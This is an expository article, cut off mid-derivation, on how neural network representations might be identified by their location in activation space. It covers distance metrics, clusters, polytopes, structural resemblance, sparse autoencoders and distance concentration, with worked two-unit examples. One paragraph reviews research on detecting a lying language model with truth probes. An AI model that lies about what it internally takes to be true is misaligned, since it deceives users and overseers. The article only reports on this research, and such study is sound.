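# Identifying neural network representations by their location in activation space

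## Activation space and what counts as one representation

An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the total, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is called the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are right. For any one input, such as a photograph or a word, the activations of a layer's units form a list of numbers called the layer's activation vector. Researchers often treat this vector as the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension for each unit.

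Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists describe some of these internal states as representations, meaning states that stand for things such as cats, dates or the mood of a sentence. Which aspect of the activations stands for these things is an open question. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), no theory of how large language models organise meaning internally is generally accepted. One old and natural proposal is that a representation is whatever occupies a certain place in activation space, so a researcher can identify it, and recognise it again, by its location. Testing this proposal requires a way to measure distance, a decision about what kind of geometrical object a representation is, and a criterion for when two states count as the same representation.

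### A space with two dimensions, and one with 4,096

A hypothetical network sorts photographs into cats and trucks, using a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of only two units. Three photographs of cats produce the activation vectors (1, 4), (2, 4) and (1, 5). Three photographs of trucks produce (5, 1), (6, 1) and (5, 2). Plotted with the first unit's activation on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical, the cats form a small group at the upper left and the trucks form another at the lower right. The straight diagonal line where the two activations are equal separates the groups. This arrangement is a by-product of training, and no programmer assigned trucks to the first unit.

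Actual networks can show the same pattern. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes a network with three hidden units that sorts reflectance spectra into five colours. These spectra measure how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. Points for the same colour lie in roughly the same part of activation space.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces an activation vector for each token at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weights model from Meta, the vector passed from one layer to the next has 4,096 numbers, so each vector is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Nobody can draw such a space, but the arithmetic of coordinates is the same as in two or three dimensions. Researchers study it with very large samples. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) used 100 million activation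 vectors to fit each of its statistical models of a layer.

### Two ways to measure closeness

"Close together" means nothing without a metric, a rule for calculating the distance between two points. Euclidean distance is what a ruler measures. One subtracts the coordinates, squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

The cat vectors (1, 4) and (2, 4) are √(1² + 0²) = 1 apart. The distance from the cat vector (1, 4) to the truck vector (5, 1) is √(4² + 3²) = 5.

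Cosine similarity disregards how long the vectors are and compares only which way they point from the origin. One multiplies the coordinates pair by pair, adds the products (this sum is the dot product), and divides by the two lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For (1, 4) and (5, 1), the dot product is 5 + 4 = 9 and the lengths are about 4.12 and 5.10. Dividing the dot product by the product of the lengths gives 0.43. The two cat vectors, (1, 4) and (2, 4), have a similarity of 0.98.

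The measures agree on the first six photographs, but they would disagree on a seventh that produced (2, 8). Its Euclidean distance from the cat at (1, 4) is about 4.1, not much less than the distance from that cat to a truck. Its cosine similarity with (1, 4) is exactly 1, higher than that of any other photograph. Whether the seventh photograph belongs with the cats therefore depends partly on the metric, and the vectors alone don't determine which metric is appropriate. The next layer of the network is probably a better guide, because some differences between vectors change what that layer computes and others have little effect.

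Raw distances from layers of different sizes are not comparable, because the same difference per unit adds up to a larger distance in a wider layer. Two vectors that differ by 0.1 on every unit are 0.14 apart in two dimensions and 6.4 apart in 4,096. In many dimensions, distances between vectors can also become nearly equal relative to their size, an effect called distance concentration.

### Vehicle and content

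Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend this distinction to researchers who try to explain networks by their internal workings, because the field's favourite term, "feature", is used for both. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from one influential paper, which in some places treats features as parts of the network, "connected by weights", and in others as things in the picture, such as a cat's eyes and whiskers. Even when "feature" refers to something inside the network, it has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation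 space, and elements of a learned dictionary.

The proposal about location is primarily about vehicles. The group at the upper left of the graph may be the network's vehicle for cats, but if all three cat photographs show furry animals indoors, the plot alone gives no reason to prefer "cat" as the content over "fur" or "indoors". Choosing among them requires a theory of content, which might appeal to the inputs that produce the state, its effects on the output, or its relations with other vehicles.

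*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three usages of "represents", from loose to strict. In the loosest, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The second requires that the information bear on the system's goals, or that it be in a format later processing could exploit. Researchers commonly test for such a format by checking whether a weighted sum of the activations recovers the information. The third requires that the system use the state, meaning that the state affects later processing or behaviour. The paper does not treat the stricter usages as more correct, and the loosest is fine for some purposes. A plot in which cats and trucks fall into separate groups shows that the layer carries information distinguishing them, and perhaps that later processing could exploit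 its format, but it doesn't show that the system uses that information.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires both information and use, and adds that a representation must be able to misrepresent. This last condition matters for individuation because identifying an error requires a standard for when different inputs activate the same vehicle. Suppose that a truck upholstered in fake fur produces (1, 4). Calling this an error assumes that the network already had a vehicle with the content "cat" and that the truck activated that same vehicle.

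### Three tasks

Individuating a representation means saying what distinguishes it from others in the same network and what makes it the same representation when it recurs on new inputs or in another network. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea, 2003) sets conditions, relevant to all three cases, for any account of representational vehicles. The account should abstract from particular activation patterns and weights, capture something that could be the network's mechanism, apply to other networks trained on the same problem, and help to explain why a trained network responds correctly to inputs outside its training set.

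Telling representations apart depends partly on how finely we divide them. The six photographs might involve two representations, one for cats and one for trucks, or six, one for each photograph, or some number in between if the network also distinguishes tabbies from Siamese. Recognizing a representation when it recurs requires a rule that covers vectors the network has never produced before. If two vectors needed identical coordinates to count as the same representation, hardly any representation would occur twice in a layer with 4,096 finely varying activations.

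Comparing locations across networks is harder still. Suppose a second network, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights, learns the same solution but with its two hidden units swapped. The cat that produced (1, 5) in the original network now produces (5, 1), which was the location of a truck in the original. Applying the original network's coordinates to the second would give the wrong answer for every photograph, even though the distances between photographs are unchanged. Networks can also differ by more than a swap, and those with different numbers of units do not even have coordinates to match, as Townsend points out.

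Some researchers hope to detect when a language model is lying by finding an internal state that encodes what the model takes to be true and comparing it with the model's output. Williams and colleagues describe the history of this work. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell, and separately Burns and colleagues, recovered the truth or falsity of statements from activation vectors, and Azaria and Mitchell wrote of extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann replied that the existing probes (simple classifiers that take activation vectors as input) generalised poorly, and that a state that carries information is not a belief unless the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark then assembled new datasets and intervened on the activations to check for effects on the output. A researcher who says that a model "represents" the truth of a sentence has to specify which internal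 state does so. Otherwise, nobody can check whether the same state appears in another dataset or know what to alter in an experiment.

### Candidate vehicles

In *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace observes that to re-identify a vehicle, researchers searching for memories in the brain must know exactly what they are trying to re-identify. The same is true of representations in neural networks, and the literature offers several kinds of candidate object.

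The simplest candidate for a representation is a point, meaning one exact activation vector. A cluster, the vehicle Shea favours, is a group of vectors closer to one another than to the rest. A polytope is a flat-sided region whose boundaries are set by the thresholds of the network's units or outputs. If the example network's output switches from "truck" to "cat" wherever the second activation exceeds the first, everything above the diagonal is one polytope, including vectors such as (0, 500) that no photograph will produce.

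In the usual reading, set out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a direction in activation space encodes a property, and how far a vector extends along it encodes the property's strength. Subtracting the average truck vector from the average cat vector gives the direction (−4, 3), or (−0.8, 0.6) after scaling to length 1. The dot product of each photograph's vector with the scaled vector gives scores between 0.8 and 2.2 for the cats and between −4.2 and −2.8 for the trucks.

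Some properties can't be described as more or less of one thing. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) treats the representation of an ordered quantity as a curve that may bend through many dimensions. A cyclical quantity would give a loop, and a two-dimensional one, such as position on a map, would give a sheet. In Llama 2-7b, Modell fitted such a curve to the release years of songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020.

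Finally, the vehicle might be the whole pattern of distances among the activation vectors, in which each point matters only through its relations to the others. The exchange of units described above does not change this pattern. But as Mallory explains in *Representation in LLMs*, relations between vehicles represent something only if the network performs operations that use them. He argues that language models meet this requirement because their attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, compute dot products between vectors.

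The photograph at (2, 8) shows how much these candidates differ. It is a different point from (1, 4) but lies in the same polytope. Whether it belongs to the same cluster depends on the metric. Its value along the cat direction is 3.2, compared with 1.6 for (1, 4), so it has the same property at twice the strength.

This list of candidates may be incomplete. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a vehicle for a content such as "the two shapes are the same" need not be a set of points, and may have to be specified by the operations that would put the system into the relevant state. There also need not be a single correct candidate. Mallory holds that a single language model contains several kinds of vehicle. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge each way of dividing it up by how well it supports explanation,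 prediction and intervention. That seems reasonable, but a pluralist still has to say which vehicle each particular claim is about.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Much current work on language models treats directions in activation space as the unit of representation. One reason is that a layer with *n* units has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, while a language model seems to need far more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two by using directions that were no longer perpendicular, which is called superposition.

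Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Five directions spread evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each neighbouring direction. A decoder that subtracts 0.31 from each reading and sets negative results to zero removes the false signal, but it also shrinks the true one to 0.69. If several features are active at once, the errors can add up, so the scheme works only when activity is sparse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each of them to within a given tolerance.

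*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes an activation vector as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. On this view, two tokens can share a concept and still lie far apart because the rest of their sums differ. Proximity in the full space depends on the whole sum, so a researcher who wants to study a single concept has to separate it from the others first.

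A sparse autoencoder is a tool for attempting that separation. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activation vectors of the first. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it turns a vector *x* into a longer list of strengths *f* and then rebuilds an approximation of *x* from that list:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

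Here σ is a function such as the one that sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the numbers in the *W*s and *b*s to make the rebuilding accurate while pushing most entries of *f* towards zero. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is a direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. The autoencoder expresses every activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of these directions plus a constant. A direction may correspond to something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for which Templeton and colleagues found one in 2024.

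It is less clear how much of the dictionary reflects the model rather than the autoencoder used to find it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that about 70% of the features differ between autoencoders trained on the same model and data from different random starting points. The paper's own measurements, on five models whose activation vectors spread very unevenly over directions, found more overlap across the whole dictionary, with 47–63% of features shared. Among the 50 features ranked most important to the model, where one would expect the most agreement, only 5–11% were shared.

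## Philosophical arguments for identifying representations by place

Philosophers argued about places in activation space through the 1990s, well before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder. Their dispute concerned connectionist networks, the small neural networks that cognitive scientists built as models of thinking. One side held that these networks have internal states with contents, and that the geometry of activation space shows which states these are. The other doubted that a position in such a space could determine the content of anything.

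### State-space semantics and the problem of different axes

The philosopher Paul Churchland defended what he called state-space semantics, on which the content of an activation vector depends on its location in the layer's activation space. In his early version, as Shea reconstructs it, location meant position along the axes, and each axis had its own meaning. Connectionist researchers already interpreted output units this way. In NETtalk, a 1987 network that converts written English into speech sounds, each output unit stands for one phoneme. Researchers extended the practice to hidden units by asking what the inputs that excite a given unit have in common. This was often a complicated property, which they called a microfeature, and they took the whole vector to represent a mixture of microfeatures.

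Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that, on this view, networks with different numbers of units cannot share any contents. For example, one layer might have units for "wet" and "potable", and another might have those two and a third for "H2O". Every vector in the larger space has a value for H2O, even if it is zero, so none has exactly the content of a vector in the smaller space. Two representations can't have the same content by virtue of having the same position if their positions belong to different spaces. The two cat-and-truck networks with swapped units raise a similar difficulty for networks of equal size.

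Churchland changed his account in 1998, after Laakso and Cottrell found that networks with different numbers of hidden units arranged the same colour samples at similar relative distances. He now held that a point's content depends on its position relative to all the other contentful points in the space and on its causal relations with stable features of the outside world, and no longer on the space's axes.

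Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, took this as an attempt to save theories of meaning in case nobody can say what makes two states mean the same thing. They repeated the argument about dimensions and added that similarity of content makes no sense unless identity of content does. Shea agrees with the added premise but doesn't think it hurts Churchland. A theory can define identical content and also predict that no two actual networks will have it, in which case the theory uses similarity for its explanations. Under Churchland's revised account, two arrangements would have to match perfectly for content to be identical. Two networks would match perfectly if they had the same design and starting weights and received the same training samples in the same order.

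Shea thinks the argument about dimensions depends on the microfeature reading, which Churchland had given up. Once contents no longer attach to single units, an extra unit need not add an extra meaning. He thinks the misunderstanding of Churchland was excusable, because Churchland also said in his 1998 paper that he stood by his earlier replies.

 

A milder difficulty remains if a point's content depends on its relations to all the others. A network that also learns to recognise buses then has a different arrangement of points and, strictly, a different content for "cat". Calvo Garzón raised a related objection in 2003, arguing that networks trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, would almost certainly arrange their points differently. Shea avoids the problem by giving these relations a smaller role.

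### Shea's clusters

In his thesis and its published version, *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007), Shea asks what the vehicles of content are before asking what they represent. Sceptics had dismissed trained networks as "brute associationism", meaning that a network has enough spare capacity to fit its training data and there is nothing more to explain. Listing the weights does not answer them, because two networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights usually end up with no obvious similarity between their weights, yet both give the right answers.

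Shea's four conditions on a vehicle address this problem. Networks that do the same thing differ in their weights, so the vehicle has to abstract away from the weights while still being part of the mechanism. Memorised associations alone would not explain correct answers to new inputs, so the vehicle has to help explain them.

He proposes that each vehicle is a cluster of hidden vectors. To find the clusters, a researcher trains the network until it classifies most of the training samples correctly, freezes the weights, presents the samples again and records the hidden vector for each sample that the network classifies correctly. The researcher then calculates the distance between every pair of vectors and groups them so that each vector is close to every other member of its group and far from the rest.

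This procedure defines "close" relative to the volume that the correctly classified points fill in that layer, so it needs no distance scale that applies across networks. Shea still has to choose a metric for the layer, and he accepts that clusters may have vague boundaries.

Shea offers a bolder and a more modest version of the idea. In the bolder version, all vectors within a cluster count as the same vehicle, much as a digital computer counts every voltage between 0 and 1.4 volts as a 0. If later layers respond to differences within a cluster, Shea adds a finer level of description to capture them. The modest version takes the centres of the clusters as basic and describes every other vector as a combination of them. In the cat-and-truck network, the centres are about (1.33, 4.33) and (5.33, 1.33), and the photograph at (2, 8) is about 1.88 times the cat centre minus 0.09 times the truck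 centre. This works for any vector in two dimensions because the two centres span the space. In a layer with 4,096 units and twenty clusters, almost no vector would be a combination of the centres.

The argument that clusters have content starts from how networks handle new inputs. Modellers have often found that a photograph from outside the training set produces a hidden vector that falls into an existing cluster, even though the network has never processed that input pattern. Described in terms of clusters, the network performs the same operation on the new photograph as on the old ones. If it also regularly gives the right answer, luck is a poor explanation. Shea's explanation is that the new photograph shares a task-relevant property with the old ones in the cluster, and that the hidden layer tracks this property. He takes this to be an explanation in terms of content.

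Under his rule, a cluster represents the property that its samples share, that distinguishes them from those in other clusters, and that is causally or constitutively relevant to what the outputs represent. This property can differ from the output categories. For example, NETtalk's hidden layer separated vowels from consonants, although its training targets were individual phonemes.

The rule partly answers the question that the plot of cats and trucks left open. It excludes "indoors" as the content of the cat cluster unless being indoors has some lawful connection with being a cat. "Fur" is harder to exclude. The rule also allows for error, because a new photograph can land in a cluster without having the property that the cluster represents.

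However, neat clusters aren't enough for content. Shea retells the story of an unpublished network that learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks, then failed on a new batch. The original tank photographs had been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned the difference in light. Even if its hidden vectors formed two tidy groups, Shea's argument would give no reason to ascribe content to them, since the network failed on new photographs and the light has nothing to do with whether a tank is present.

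A network can also perform correctly on new inputs without relying on clusters. Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, discusses families of representations in which one systematic rule gives similar vehicles similar contents. Honeybees signal the distance to nectar by the number of waggles in a dance. Even if no bee had ever found nectar at 400 metres, a four-waggle dance would send other bees the right distance, because a single mechanism converts any number of waggles into a flight distance. A hidden layer that encoded size along a direction could handle new sizes in the same way, even if its points were spread evenly. Success on new inputs therefore supports an explanation based on clusters only when the points are clustered.

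### From "close together" to "treated alike"

Shea argues that clusters belong to the mechanism because the next layer treats nearby vectors similarly. The weights stay fixed after training, so the next layer's activations vary only with the hidden vector, and nearby vectors are similar inputs to that calculation. Shea adds that only proximity ensures similar treatment whatever the weights are. A network that has to give two photographs the same label can therefore make progress by bringing their vectors closer together, and clusters show how much progress it has made.

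The part about nearby vectors is sound, and it has a mathematical form. For a layer that multiplies a vector *a* by weights *W*, adds *b* and applies a function σ,

$$\lVert \sigma(Wa+b)-\sigma(Wa'+b)\rVert \le L\,\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert a-a'\rVert$$

Here *L* is the steepest slope of σ, which is 1 for the function that sets negative values to zero, and ‖*W*‖ is the largest factor by which the weights can lengthen a vector. Halving the distance between two hidden vectors halves the maximum difference between their effects on the next layer.

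But the inequality doesn't determine where one group ends and another begins. A series of 101 pictures could gradually turn a cat into a truck, with hidden vectors spaced 0.05 apart on the line from (1, 4) to (5, 1). The next layer would respond almost identically to neighbouring pictures, even though the first and last belong to different categories. The original six photographs had a gap between the groups partly because nobody had chosen pictures that would fill it. Adding the 101 pictures removes the gap without changing any weights, so clusters depend on the set of samples as well as the network. Shea accepts that external samples help determine what the vehicles are, and that his method presupposes a standard of correct output.

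A small difference in activations can also change the output. Suppose the output is "cat" whenever the second activation exceeds the first. The vectors (3, 3.01) and (3.01, 3) are only 0.014 apart but get different labels. The inequality still holds, because the quantity the output unit calculates, the second activation minus the first, changes by only 0.02, which is enough to cross the threshold.

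Distant vectors can have the same effect. The vectors (1, 4) and (101, 104) are 141 apart, but the second activation exceeds the first by 3 in both, so the output unit responds identically to both. Shea grants that trained networks draw scattered points together, and says they must do so to succeed. He still calls proximity "equivalent to similar treatment", which is too strong.

The architecture also guarantees similar treatment for some points that are far apart. Whenever a layer has more units than the next one, a hidden vector can move any distance in certain directions without changing the weighted sums that the next layer receives. Such directions exist whatever the weights are, although the weights determine which directions they are. In the two-unit network, it is the diagonal direction in which both activations rise by the same amount.

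*The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* describes a more general principle, that cognitive psychology individuates vehicles by the causal properties that cognitive mechanisms are sensitive to. The output unit in this example is sensitive only to the difference between the two activations. On that principle, the vehicle would be the value of the difference, and a cluster would matter only as a set of vectors with similar values.

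### Azhar's polytopes

Azhar (2014), in *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, takes the boundaries from the network's own outputs. Townsend sets out his simplest example, in which two hidden units with activations *h*₁ and *h*₂ feed one output unit:

$$y=\tanh(w_1h_1+w_2h_2+b)$$

The function tanh maps any total to a value between −1 and 1. A threshold divides these outputs into two groups, each indicating a different class of input. Azhar also allows two thresholds, with outputs between them indicating neither class.

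With weights of 2 and 3, a *b* of 0.3 and a single threshold at zero, the boundary is the line 2*h*₁ + 3*h*₂ + 0.3 = 0. The vector (0.5, 0.5) gives an output of 0.99 and (−0.5, −0.5) gives −0.98, so the two vectors lie in different polytopes. A network with several output units has several such boundaries, which cut its activation space into smaller pieces.

Azhar assigns contents to the polytopes by mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Each pairing of an input class *x* with a polytope *y* contributes

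$$p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that an input belongs to the class and its hidden vector falls in the polytope. The content of the polytope is the class with the largest contribution.

Suppose the cat-and-truck network processes five photographs of cats and five of trucks, and one cat photograph falls on the truck side, so that side receives six of the ten. The contribution for trucks is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.3) = 0.37, and for cats it is 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.3) = −0.16. The polytope therefore represents trucks, and the cat photograph in it is an error.

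Azhar also offers a solution to the disjunction problem, the problem of explaining why a state that both trucks and the occasional cat cause doesn't mean "truck or that sort of cat". The formula alone does not rule out that meaning. If "truck or that sort of cat" were on the list of classes, it would cover exactly the six photographs in the polytope and contribute 0.44, more than "truck". In the example Townsend describes, the candidates are the classes the network was trained to distinguish, and the result depends on that restriction. Shea also needs a restriction, and admits only properties that could appear in natural laws.

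Polytopes have exact boundaries, which do not depend on a metric or on the choice of samples. But they also contain much unused space. Townsend points out that in Azhar's own examples the activation vectors sometimes occupy only a small part of their polytope. A more serious problem is that polytopes explain little. Saying that the network labelled a new photograph "cat" because its hidden vector fell in the region that produces the label "cat" nearly repeats the fact to be explained. Shea explains more by appealing to a property that the new sample shares with earlier ones.

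Townsend argues that a cluster of correctly classified points must lie inside a single polytope. This holds if the cluster corresponds to one output category, but NETtalk's vowel cluster covers many phonemes and so would extend across several output regions. Clusters can therefore reveal an intermediate category, such as vowels, that polytopes defined by the final output divide up.

Townsend raises another objection to both accounts and credits it to Jon Opie. Networks transform particular activation vectors, never whole regions, so it is hard to see how a region could cause anything. In reply, Townsend suggests that every vector in the region is a vehicle and that all of them have the same content. The region then determines which vectors share a content, and the individual vectors are the causes.

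### Structural resemblance

Shea holds that the distances between clusters help to identify the clusters but are not part of their contents. On his view, two networks can share a vehicle for cats even if they arrange everything else differently. Gerard O'Brien and Opie, whose work Townsend describes, hold that the arrangement matters to content.

O'Brien and Opie use a map as their model. If city A is closer to city B than to city C, the dots for A and B are also closer together on the map. They call this second-order resemblance, because the likeness is between two sets of relations. The relations in one set can differ in kind from those in the other. On a weather map, for example, the spacing between isobars, which are lines of equal atmospheric pressure, corresponds to how steeply the pressure changes.

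More formally, one system resembles another in this way if at least some of its objects and relations map one-to-one onto those in the other, so that whenever a relation holds between objects in the first system, the corresponding relation holds between their counterparts. In a network that recognises faces, the first system's objects are activation vectors and its relations are distances. Photographs of the same person produce vectors that lie close together, and the vectors for people who look alike are closer together than those for people who don't.

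This account keeps information that a bolder cluster account discards, because it allows two vectors in the same region to have slightly different contents. Churchland similarly claimed that a point near a prototype, or typical example, represents a typical member of the category, and that a point on a boundary represents something ambiguous.

Laakso and Cottrell observed that standard training can push activation vectors towards the edges and corners of the space, and Townsend found the same in colour networks with two or three hidden units. The middle of a region may then be nearly empty, so a researcher cannot assume that the most typical example lies there.

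A larger problem is that an arrangement can mirror the world without the network using it. Shea's 2023 article distinguishes organised families of representations from structural representation, in which a relation between vehicles itself represents a relation between things. Bee dances for similar distances are similar, but bees never compare two dances, so the similarity itself represents nothing. Place cells, found in a part of the brain involved in navigation called the hippocampus, are each active when the animal is at a particular location. When the animal plans a route, chains of place cells activate one another, and it chooses the shortest route by choosing the shortest chain. Because the animal uses the relation between the cells in this way, that relation plausibly represents the nearness of the locations.

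The cat-and-truck network is like the bees. It processes one photograph at a time, and none of its units receives the distance between two photographs' vectors. By Shea's standard, the distances represent nothing, however well they match the visual similarities between cats. O'Brien and Opie suggest that networks may get their abilities from such a match. The inequality above explains why similar vectors tend to produce similar responses, but that explanation doesn't require the distances to represent anything.

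### Directions and distances in language models

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, applies a similar requirement to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, and holds that the dot products in their attention heads meet it. An attention head converts every token's vector into a "query" and a "key", and the dot products between queries and keys determine how much information passes from one token to another. Mallory therefore counts relations between vectors, as well as directions, as vehicles of representation. Older recurrent networks compress the text they have processed into a single running vector and have no operation for calculating relations between different words' vectors.

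Mallory calls these relations distances, but a dot product is a different quantity. The dot product of (1, 4) with itself is 17, while its dot product with (2, 8), which is 4.1 away, is 34. Each attention head also applies its own weights before taking the dot products, so two heads can extract different relations from the same pair of token vectors. Mallory's argument therefore supports ascribing content to relations that a head computes, but gives much weaker support to inferring content from ordinary distances between activation vectors.

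Mallory also finds purely nominal representations in language models, where the relations between representations have no meaning. Some of the codes that stand for tokens are examples. He distinguishes the number of ways a medium can vary from the number of those ways that affect the system's operations. A vector with 4,096 coordinates can vary in 4,096 independent ways, but later layers may not use them all.

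Mallory originally defined structural representation by a partial isomorphism, which pairs each vehicle with a different content. Responding to the philosopher Corey Maley, he now prefers a homomorphism, which preserves the structure but lets several vehicles share a content. The change matters for clusters and polytopes because, under the earlier definition, the vectors (1, 4) and (2, 4) could not both represent simply "cat".

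### One network under each account

The same two-unit network has different representations under different accounts. The table applies each account to the six original photographs and a new one at (3, 3.2), just on the cat side of the diagonal.

| Account | What counts as one representation | The photograph at (3, 3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Churchland's early version | The activation of one unit, so there are two basic representations | A nearly equal mixture of two microfeatures |
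| Churchland's later version; O'Brien and Opie | One vector in its place among the others, so there are six | Something between a cat and a truck, closer to a cat |
| Shea, bolder version | One cluster, so there are two | Probably in neither cluster |
| Azhar | One side of the diagonal, so there are two | A cat |
| Mallory, applied to this network | A value along the direction that separates cats from trucks | A value between those of the two groups, closer to the cats |

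Mallory's distances play no role here because the network has no attention head to compare vectors. A language model with the same six vectors could have additional representations in the relations between them.

The accounts also differ on what happens when a researcher moves a vector from (1, 4) to (101, 104). On Azhar's account, the vector stays in the same polytope. On Shea's, it leaves the cat cluster, and on O'Brien and Opie's, it has a new place in the arrangement. The output doesn't change, which favours Azhar's account as long as the network uses only the difference between the two activations. If the network had another output unit that responded to their sum, the same move would change the network's behaviour, and the polytope boundaries would also be different.

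## What mathematics says about distance in many dimensions

Shea's clusters and O'Brien and Opie's arrangements of points both depend on distances between activation vectors. With two units, a graph shows which points are close. With thousands of units, two points from the same group can be almost as far apart as two points from different groups, even when a straight boundary would separate the groups almost perfectly. In many networks, regardless of the number of dimensions, the weights can also change in a way that alters the distances but leaves every output the same.

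### How distances become nearly equal

Suppose a researcher draws a query point and *n* data points at random, and measures the distance from the query to each data point. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, studied what happens to the shortest and longest of these distances as the number of dimensions *m* grows. Let *d*ₘ be the distance from the query to a random data point in *m* dimensions, and *p* any positive constant. Their theorem is

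$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d_m^{\,p})}{\left(E[d_m^{\,p}]\right)^2}\to 0\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;P\big(d_{\max}\le(1+\varepsilon)\,d_{\min}\big)\to 1\quad\text{for every }\varepsilon>0$$

The fraction on the left, the relative variance, measures the spread of the distances relative to their average. If it shrinks to zero, distance concentration occurs, meaning that with enough dimensions the farthest point is almost certainly no more than, say, 1% farther away than the nearest.

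The proof starts by dividing each *d*ₘᵖ by its average, which gives a quantity whose mean is 1 and whose variance is the relative variance. As that variance approaches 0, the probability that the quantity falls within any chosen tolerance of 1 approaches 1. Because the number of data points is fixed, the probability that this holds for all of them at once also approaches 1. The ratio of the farthest point's distance to the nearest point's distance therefore approaches 1.

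Independent coordinates satisfy the condition because a squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. The mean and variance of this sum both grow in proportion to *m*, so the variance divided by the squared mean falls as 1/*m*. For coordinates spread evenly between 0 and 1, this ratio is 1.4/*m*, so in 4,096 dimensions a typical distance differs from the average by less than 1%.

Distances can concentrate even when the coordinates aren't independent. Beyer and colleagues give an example in which every coordinate correlates with every other. In their simulations, distances concentrated quickly as the number of dimensions grew. With a million evenly spread points in one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. This ratio had fallen by six orders of magnitude in ten dimensions, and it was only 4 in twenty.

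The theorem concerns the gap between the farthest and nearest points relative to the size of the distances. Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000), in *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*, showed that the absolute gap need not shrink. For Euclidean distance, it approaches a constant. For Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between coordinates without squaring them, it grows as the square root of the number of dimensions. For distances that use third or higher powers in place of squares, it shrinks to zero. A query therefore still has a nearest neighbour under Euclidean distance, but the theorem does not address whether that neighbour belongs to the same category as the query.

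### Data that keep their contrast

Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved conversely that if the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1, the relative variance approaches zero. The sample must be large enough for the average of *d*ₘᵖ to lie between the smallest and largest values in it. Each point's *d*ₘᵖ divided by the average then lies between (*d*min/*d*max)ᵖ and (*d*max/*d*min)ᵖ. Both bounds approach 1, so this ratio does too.

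The last step of the proof, which concludes that the variance vanishes, needs a condition that the proof doesn't state. Very rare and very large distances can keep the variance up even when almost all distances are nearly equal. The step is valid if, for example, no distance ever exceeds a fixed multiple of the average. Under such a condition, researchers can use the converse by checking whether the relative variance of the distances stays above zero as dimensions are added. If it does, so does the contrast between near and far.

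Beyer and colleagues name several kinds of data that keep their contrast as dimensions are added. If all the coordinates of each point are equal, the points lie on a diagonal line, and adding dimensions multiplies every distance by the same factor. In their simulations, points on a plane behaved much like two-dimensional data, even with 100 coordinates. A layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe its points locally, is therefore a better guide to concentration than its number of units.

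Tight clusters are another exception, if the query falls inside one. The members of its cluster are clearly nearer than everything else but may be hard to rank among themselves, so the sensible answer is the whole cluster. If the query falls outside every cluster, the theorem applies to choosing the nearest cluster just as it does to choosing the nearest point. Shea's explanation of how networks handle new inputs depends on the same condition, because the vector for a new photograph has to land in an existing cluster.

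Durrant and Kabán also analysed data in which a hidden factor *y* influences many coordinates, so that each coordinate is *xᵢ* = *aᵢy* + *δᵢ*, where *δᵢ* is independent noise. As the number of coordinates grows, the relative variance of the squared distance from the origin approaches

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y^2)}{\left(E[y^2]+\dfrac{\sum_i E[\delta_i^2]}{\sum_i a_i^2}\right)^{2}}$$

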